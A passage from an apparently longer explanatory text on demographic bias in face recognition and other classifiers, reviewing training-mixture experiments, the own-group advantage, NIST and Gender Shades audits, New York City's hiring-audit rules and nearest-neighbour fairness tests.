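Face recognition differs from diagnosis. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program declares a match if two lists are similar enough. The people in the test are not in the training data, so no training example has the right answer for them. Exemplar-based generalisation can only affect the result indirectly, through the measure of similarity that the network learns. No combination of group and label is missing either, since a group's photographs can supply both matching and non-matching pairs.

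In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained 80 models, each on one of a dataset's four racial categories. They used four training methods and trained five models for each combination of method and category. Each category had 7,000 people in the training data and 6,000 pairs of photographs in the test. Half of the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the average accuracy for ArcFace, the method that tended to do best.

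| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Models trained on African faces were the best at recognising African faces, and the same was true for Caucasian faces. But with all four methods, models trained on African or Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better than models trained on Asian faces did, and Indian faces better than models trained on Indian faces did.

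Gwilliam and colleagues suggest that models trained on Asian or Indian faces may have scored low because those faces fill more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, while African and Caucasian faces are similar in size in both. If so, the low figures in those two rows reflect how the photographs were collected more than anything about the faces.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) ran a less extreme test in *Frequency Matters*. They trained one network on all four categories, with about 7,000 people in each, and four more networks, each with a different category removed. Accuracy dropped sharply for whichever group was missing. Removing Caucasian faces was the only change that made accuracy more even across groups. The four networks were also each trained on a quarter fewer images than the first, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell most for the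 missing group.

### The dispute over balanced datasets

Gwilliam and colleagues then trained ArcFace on 89 mixtures of the four categories, always with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured unevenness as the variance of the four categories' accuracies, which is zero when all four are equal.

| Training mixture | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
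| Balanced | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 15.2 |

Training on African faces alone gave higher average accuracy and more even results across groups than balanced training. Another mixture gave the most even results, but mainly by lowering accuracy for Caucasian faces by almost nine points, and no group did better than under balanced training.

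The mixture in the last row is more useful to the people whose faces the program has to recognise. All four groups had higher accuracy than under balanced training, including the Asian and Indian groups, which had no faces in the training data. This mixture has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table but also the highest variance. The African-only mixture has slightly lower worst-group accuracy than balanced training. Whether a mixture counts as fairer than balanced training therefore depends on the metric.

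The balanced mixture's result may also be more uneven than usual by chance. Gwilliam and colleagues report no margins of error for the mixtures, and a one-point change in the Caucasian accuracy changes the variance by about 3. Of the 22 mixtures closest to balance, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced one, even though they lean towards different groups. Their average variance was 11.4. The African-only result of 8.8 is still lower, but its advantage over that average is roughly half its advantage over the balanced result.

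Varying the sex ratio produces a similar pattern. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews experiments by Albiero and colleagues, who varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the numbers of people and images constant. The figures below show how often the program correctly matched two photographs of the same Caucasian person, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000.

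| Women in training data | Men | Women | Men's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 4.6 |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% | −6.8 |

Balancing the training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The first quarter of the data raised accuracy for men from 90.9% to 98.6%, while the other three quarters added less than a percentage point. Results can therefore differ greatly between a group that is absent from the training data and one that has a modest share, even though people might describe both as underrepresented.

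Researchers disagree about what these results mean for dataset builders. Gwilliam and colleagues argue that balance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal accuracy. A possible reply is that the datasets were never really balanced. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) treats ethnicity as a matter of degree and finds that equal numbers of people in each category do not make a dataset balanced. Two people with the same label may differ greatly, and an exemplar-based learner would respond to how closely they resemble other people, not to the label.

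The number of images per person matters as well as the number of people. Gwilliam and colleagues added the same number of images for one category in two ways, either as new photographs of people already in the data or as photographs of new people. New photographs of the same people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison, often for several categories at once.

Newer work uses artificial faces, which developers can produce in any proportion. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports that training on its balanced set of artificial faces gave an average ratio of 1.10 between the highest and lowest racial error rates on five benchmarks, compared with 1.53 for another artificial dataset. Overall accuracy was lower, though, and the ratio can improve simply because error rates rise for every group. For example, if error rates of 1% and 2% rise to 20% and 21%, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.05.

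### Harder photographs

Some of the gap between women and men comes from the test images. In the photographs that Albiero and colleagues studied, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, largely because women's hairstyles cover more of the face. The researchers kept the same network, which had been trained on mostly male data, but selected and masked the photographs so that both sexes showed the same amount of face. The network was then no more likely to fail to recognise African American and Caucasian women than men. But women still had more false matches, in which the network mistakes two different people for the same person, so visible face area explains only one of the two kinds of error.

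The result is weaker for everyday photographs. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023) controlled for brightness, image quality and head angle, which vary widely in datasets that others had described as balanced. Equalising the visible face area then reduced the difference between the sexes on matching pairs by 24% on average, and by up to 45% for Asian faces, but slightly increased it for Indian faces. Removing men with facial hair made the difference larger again, so balancing one characteristic can unbalance another.

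Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, cite earlier evidence that some groups had lower accuracy even with a separate classifier for each group, and even with algorithms that involve no training, where uneven training data cannot be the cause.

### Separating the explanations

When accuracy falls with distance from the training group, exemplar-based generalisation is one possible cause. The others are harder images in one group, features that the network has learned less well for that group, and real differences in how the features relate to the label. Training on each group and testing on both makes it possible to remove some of these. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy of a classifier trained on group A and tested on group B. The own-group advantage is then

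½ × [acc(A, A) + acc(B, B) − acc(A, B) − acc(B, A)]

If group B's test images are harder, the difficulty lowers both acc(B, B) and acc(A, B), so it cancels. The same happens if group A's training images are poor, because their poor quality lowers both acc(A, A) and acc(A, B).

In the ArcFace results for single racial categories, the own-group advantage is positive for all six pairs of categories, ranging from 5 points for Caucasian and Indian faces to 12 for African and Asian faces. Asian-trained models recognise Asian faces poorly, but the advantage is still positive because they recognise other faces even worse. For men and women, the advantage is about 6 points in the Caucasian photographs, 8 in the coronary data and 3 in the heart failure data. Harder images and poor training data therefore do not fully explain these results, although the calculation assumes that each affects accuracy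 by the same number of points in both comparisons.

Using simulated patients rules out differences in image quality. *Digital twin for sex-specific identification of class III antiarrhythmic drugs* trained classifiers to recognise a type of heart drug from its effects on computer models of male and female hearts. One type of classifier had an AUC of 0.866 on female patients when trained on female patients, and 0.836 when trained on male ones. The simulations differ between the sexes by design, so real differences between groups can probably produce an own-group advantage even without poor data.

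In chest X-rays, the signs of disease do not seem to conflict much between men and women. Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy when they replaced half of the same-sex training images with images of the other sex. Accuracy should have fallen if the signs contradicted each other.

The simple exemplar models also do not explain why the X-ray classifiers had a lower AUC for a sex absent from the training data. In both the generalised context model and the kernel machine, an absent group's unfamiliar features do not affect the ranking of its members, so the AUC stays the same. The network may instead have learned features that reveal disease less clearly in the absent sex, or differences between the sexes may change which training images look most similar to a new one.

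Gong and colleagues provide some evidence that networks learn poorer features for some groups. They added filters that adapt to each racial group to a face recognition network trained on balanced data, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups fell from 1.11 to 0.60 points. Filters shared by every group had apparently suited some groups better than others, though the researchers also changed the training objective to make the groups more alike. Another test would be to keep a network's learned features fixed and retrain only its last layer on people from the group absent from the training data. If accuracy for that group recovered, the features were good enough and the problem was how the network used them.

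None of these studies compares a zero-shot condition with a partial-exposure condition, as Dasgupta and colleagues did to identify exemplar-based generalisation. Larrazabal and colleagues have the zero-shot condition, in networks trained only on men. Adding X-rays of healthy women, but none of women with the disease, to the training data would create the partial-exposure condition. A rule-based network should then detect disease in women at least as well as before, while an exemplar-based one should miss more cases. Researchers would need to report the true positive rate for women at a fixed threshold, because the AUC could stay the same even if the network missed more cases.

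## Audits of systems in use

Outside auditors can rarely retrain a commercial classifier, so they collect test cases with known answers from each demographic group, run the system on them and compare the error rates. They can do this even when the company keeps its training data and software secret, and it tests the system as it is actually used. But auditors cannot tell from error rates alone why one group gets worse results.

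### Algorithms from two regions

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an international test of face recognition algorithms. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used the results to test whether algorithms, like people, do better on faces from their own part of the world, a pattern psychologists call the other-race effect.

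Researchers combined eight algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into a "Western" algorithm, and five from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" one. To do this, they put the algorithms' similarity scores on a common scale and added them. Each pair of photographs had one taken under controlled lighting and one taken somewhere like a corridor. The first experiment used all available pairs of people aged 18 to 35, about 205,000 East Asian pairs and 3.36 million Caucasian pairs.

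Security systems require low false accept rates, meaning that the algorithm rarely identifies two different people as the same person. At these rates, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces.

The second experiment used only 40 pairs from each race, matched on sex and age group, and measured accuracy by AUC, which covers all false accept rates. Both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western algorithm. Twenty-six students who judged the same pairs also showed an other-race effect, though race affected their accuracy less than it affected the algorithms'.

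The two experiments differed in which faces were easier overall, but in both, each algorithm did relatively better on faces from its own region. If an algorithm's region is a proxy for its training group, the own-group advantage is positive in both experiments. The second experiment could not test low false accept rates because it had only 20 non-matching pairs per race, so a single false accept gives a rate of 5%.

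Phillips and colleagues could not examine the training data because developers had submitted finished programs. They knew that all the developers had taken part in an earlier contest whose data were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. They suggest that the East Asian developers had also used more East Asian faces of their own, but call their explanation tentative.

Older experiments in which researchers controlled the training support this explanation. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) reviews an early neural network that was more accurate on whichever race formed the majority of its training data. About a decade later, another study found differences between races in models that learned their features from training data but not in models with preset features. Learned features therefore seem to matter, although a network can learn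 features that suit the majority without comparing new faces with stored examples.

### One threshold for every group

Cavazos and colleagues also ran their own tests on four algorithms, three of them deep neural networks. All four needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to reach the same false accept rate. A system with one threshold for everyone would therefore confuse two East Asian people more often than two Caucasian people. The gap in accuracy between races grew with the difficulty of the photographs, so an audit that uses easy photographs can make a system look fairer than it will be in practice.

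*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four algorithms on police photographs of 10,350 African American and 2,769 Caucasian people. With a fixed threshold, all four had more false matches for African Americans, but generally failed less often to match two photographs of the same African American person. When the groups were compared at equal false match rates, two algorithms looked better for Caucasians and two looked better for African Americans. That comparison gives each group its own threshold, so it does not describe a system that uses one threshold for everyone.

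One of the networks was trained on a dataset with an estimated five or six Caucasian people for every African American. It still separated matching from non-matching pairs about equally well in both groups. The average scores of the two kinds of pairs were 6.69 standard deviations apart for African Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians. African American pairs scored higher overall, whether or not they matched. A group that is scarce in the training data can therefore have more false matches even when the network distinguishes its members well.

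### NIST's demographic tests

For a 2019 report, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs and found demographic differences in most of them. Searches of a database of 1.6 million police photographs produced more false positives for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*). This was not true of every algorithm, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, so accuracy does not seem to require large gaps between groups.

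NIST still publishes results for individual algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*. Its table, last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates across groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. The two people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test more demanding, because a young woman and an old man are easy to tell apart. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues had already found in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (2012) that estimates of accuracy depend heavily on the demographic mix of the non-matching faces.

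Small false match rates become much larger in a search. If a program compares a photograph with N other people, and each comparison has an independent probability f of a false match, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate is 3 in 100,000 per comparison, a search of a database of 1,000 people has about a 3% chance of producing at least one false match. For a group with a rate ten times higher, the chance is 26%. These figures assume that the search compares the person with each entry separately. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not work this way, so these need their own tests.

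The two kinds of error tend to have different causes. According to NIST, failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality, which suffers, for example, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives pairs of different people from one group higher similarity scores than such pairs from another group. NIST lists underrepresentation in the training data as one possible cause. A network that has learned from few members of a group may represent the group's members mainly by what they have in common, which would raise the scores of all pairs within the group.

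False matches can do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. It also reports that federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, and that they noted higher false positive rates in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities.

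### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of commercial face software concerned a simpler task, deciding whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They found that two existing benchmarks consisted of about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin type labels. These are the error rates:

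| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus precision, but the totals in their table fit much better if it is the share of each subgroup that the product misclassified.)

The gender classifiers' overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, which hid the high error rate for darker-skinned women. Error rates by skin type alone would also have been misleading. Face++ made almost no errors on darker-skinned men but labelled about a third of darker-skinned women as men, so it may simply have misplaced the boundary between men and women for darker faces. IBM's product made many errors on both subgroups, so moving the boundary would have reduced errors for one but increased them for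 the other.

Image quality does not seem to explain the gap. The South African photographs were the most consistent in pose and lighting. In these photographs, error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%. None of the products misclassified a lighter-skinned woman, but the photographs included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for this group could have been as high as 13%.

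This may be an example of the missing-cell problem in a real product. The label is "woman" or "man" and the group is skin type, so darker-skinned women form a single cell. The companies did not disclose their training data, but the benchmark IJB-A gives an idea of the datasets available at the time. It was 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men.

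With those shares and a = 0.2, the generalised context model gives a lighter-skinned woman a 0.62 or 0.63 chance of the correct label. A darker-skinned woman's chance is between 0.58 and 0.62, depending on how much skin type affects similarity. Men outnumber women by three or four to one in both groups, so this mix makes women harder to classify than men, but darker-skinned women only slightly harder to classify than lighter-skinned women. If the products did generalise from exemplars, their training data must have been more uneven than this, or other features must have mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

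In a follow-up audit published in 2019, Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by at least 17 percentage points at all three companies. The difficulty of the photographs therefore had not made the original gap unavoidable. But a lower error rate is not enough to tell whether a company added training data, changed its network or moved a threshold.

### When test sets disagree

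Building a good test set is expensive. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people photographed gave consent, received payment and described their own pronouns and ancestry. The project spent about $308,500 collecting images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the researchers' time.

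Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces in a picture and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Models more often did best for younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied a lot between models. One face detector did best on women of Asian ancestry with very light skin, and another on women of African ancestry with light skin.

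Detailed labels can help explain a gap in accuracy between groups. Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. CLIP, a general-purpose model that links images and text, often got a person's gender wrong when their hair did not fit the stereotype, such as a man with long hair. The errors were concentrated in unusual combinations of label (gender) and distractor (hair length).

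Two test sets can give opposite results. Models were better at detecting people with darker skin on FHIBE, but better at detecting people with lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset. For one of the models, the number of visible body parts helped explain its errors. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images where most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone.

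*Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification* reports that, for three types of network, the gap between racial groups was 0.11 to 0.13 on one dataset but 0.47 to 0.49 on another. An audit's result therefore depends on the test set as well as the system, so a company could choose the test set that makes its product look best.

### People whom the audit leaves out

An audit provides no evidence about people who are absent from its test set. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that an earlier NIST report on gender classification used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Their own benchmark uses photos of members of six parliaments, none of them in Asia, although they included Face++, a classifier developed in China, partly to find out whether the other-race effect extends to gender classification.

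Even a diverse dataset has very little data on most combinations of attributes. FHIBE has 1,234 groups defined by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median group has nine images. At about six images per person, that may be only one or two people. Xiang and colleagues therefore included only groups with at least ten people when they compared the best and worst groups.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, leaves out groups with fewer than 25 test cases, counting everyone in a group regardless of label. Among 200 of the employer's applicants, about 50 would come from group B, so the group would be included even though its true positive rate would depend on only four people.

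Demographic records are often incomplete. Wang and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts collecting information about ethnic origin, and that many people choose not to disclose such details. Auditors may then infer each person's group from other features, and poor guesses can make a system look more or less biased than it is.

Guessing people's group membership will probably make an audit of an exemplar-based classifier exaggerate the gap between groups in how often qualified people are rejected. The guesses and the classifier's similarity measure may use the same features, such as postcode. The audit would then assign people to group B if they have features typical of that group, and these people are the most likely to resemble its unqualified members. It would count a qualified member of group B who looks more like group A as group A, and that person is also less likely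 to be rejected.

Tomar instead examined how missing records change an audit's recommendation. The study used US census data and compared ordinary training with four methods for making predictions fairer. Hiding some or all race and sex labels from these methods changed the audit's recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But repeating the whole audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Someone who saw only the first figure might blame the missing records for what was mostly ordinary variation. The comparison is not exact, because a new seed also changed which people were in the data. Tomar also used the full labels to measure error rates, which many real auditors cannot do.

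In the same study, setting separate thresholds for each group to achieve equalised odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst combination of race and sex. Tomar therefore proposes that an audit publish each rate along with how much it varies between reruns, the methods the audit compared and the effects on intersecting groups.

### New York City's 2% rule

New York City law allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor must calculate the selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity category, then divide each rate by that of the most selected category to get an impact ratio.

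New York City's rules on automated employment decision tools, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, say that an auditor "may exclude a category that represents less than 2% of the data" from the required impact ratio calculations. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe this as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rules, under the title *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, as enacted on 5 July 2023.

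According to the National Law Review, an auditor who leaves out a category must justify doing so and still publish its number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore work out the missing ratio themselves. But a category's percentage of applicants is a poor measure of whether it has enough data. A category with 1.9% of 1,000 applicants has 19 people, too few to estimate its selection rate precisely. With 100,000 applicants it has 1,900, enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, yet the auditor may still exclude it.

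A bigger limitation is that the impact ratio, like demographic parity, does not depend on who is qualified. For the employer's 1,000 applicants, the ratio is 0 for the classifier that rejects everyone in group B, but only 0.12 for a perfect classifier.

Mufson and colleagues note that an employer with too little past data for a statistically significant audit may use test data, as long as it explains how it obtained them. An auditor could then fill a missing cell by deliberately including qualified members of group B, but only if someone already suspects that the cell is missing.

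### Comparing people with their near neighbours

Some audits start from one person instead of a group. In situation testing, an auditor takes a rejected applicant, finds the most similar applicants from her own group and from the other group, and compares how often each set succeeded. A large difference suggests that group membership influenced the decision.

An auditor can check a decision by comparing the person with the most similar people from each group, but this requires enough similar people in both groups. Suppose an auditor has data on 200 applicants, including four qualified members of group B, and wants to know whether the tool treated one of those four fairly. If the auditor compares her with ten people from each group, the ten from group B will include only three qualified people and seven unqualified ones. If the ten from group A are all qualified, a perfect classifier would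 accept 100% of them and 30% of the ten from group B, which would look like severe discrimination. Using three neighbours from each group instead of ten avoids this false alarm, but the conclusion then depends on only three people per group.

In *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) compare the groups' success rates within a single neighbourhood around each person. They give less weight to evidence from a neighbourhood that is very small, that leaves out people who lie between its members, or that consists almost entirely of one group. They measure the mix of groups by entropy, which is 1 for an even split, 0.47 if one person in ten is from group B, and 0 if everyone belongs to the same group.

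In the example, a neighbourhood of the ten equally qualified people around the applicant would include nobody else from group B about three-quarters of the time. These checks can stop an auditor from relying on weak evidence, but they can't provide the missing group B neighbours.

The result of an audit that compares people with their nearest neighbours also depends on how it measures distance. If the measure includes features that mark group membership, such as postcode, the nearest neighbours of a qualified member of group B may all be unqualified members of that group whom the tool correctly rejected. The audit would then use the same misleading comparison as the classifier.

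*Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) audits the nearest-neighbour algorithm itself. Its method tries to prove that a decision would stay the same if the person belonged to a different group, if their other numerical features changed slightly, and if up to n training labels were wrong because of past prejudice. Because checking every possible change separately would take far too long, the method calculates the smallest and largest possible distance to each training example, collects every example that could be among the nearest neighbours, and checks whether any permitted change could alter the result. It returns either "certified" or "unknown".

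A decision with such a certificate is guaranteed to be stable but can still be wrong. Suppose a qualified applicant from group B has nine nearest neighbours, all of them unqualified members of her group. Even if four of their labels were wrong, the vote would still be five to four against her. Changing her recorded group might make no difference either, if her postcode and school keep the same people closest to her. With the number of neighbours fixed at nine, her rejection could therefore be certified. The method guards against wrong labels in the training data, but it does not account for missing examples, such as qualified members of group B.

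### What it would take to find the cause

Auditors without access to the training data can still look for the cause of a gap by changing one feature of the input and observing the effect. When Xiang and colleagues masked the people in photographs, CLIP became better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, which suggests that it had used the presence of a person as a sign of being outdoors. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry. An auditor of a hiring tool could change an applicant's postcode while keeping her qualifications the same. A large effect would show that the tool uses postcode, but it would not distinguish generalisation by similarity from an explicit rule about postcodes.

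The next most useful information is the number of training examples in each combination of group and label. A company could publish these counts without releasing anyone's records. Auditors could use them to immediately spot any combination with no examples, but not to determine how the learner handles the gap.

Suppose the only members of group B in a tool's training data are 100 unqualified people (partial exposure). To find out whether including them makes the tool reject qualified members of group B, the company would need to retrain it without them (zero-shot). It could replace them with 100 unqualified members of group A, then see whether the tool accepts more qualified members of group B at the same threshold. The company would need to train both versions several times, since changing the random seed alone can change the results. It could do all this without giving the auditor the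 data.

An auditor can delete examples from some systems and test the effect without retraining them. A nearest-neighbour classifier looks up its examples directly, so deletions take effect at once. The same is true of a language model whose prompt includes past applicants as examples. An auditor with permission to edit the prompt could run the test in an afternoon.

As in the face experiments, an improvement would not prove that the tool compares people with stored cases. For a more specific test, auditors could remove from the training data the unqualified members of group B who most resemble a particular rejected applicant, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. If the tool generalises from exemplars, removing the closest ones should help her more.
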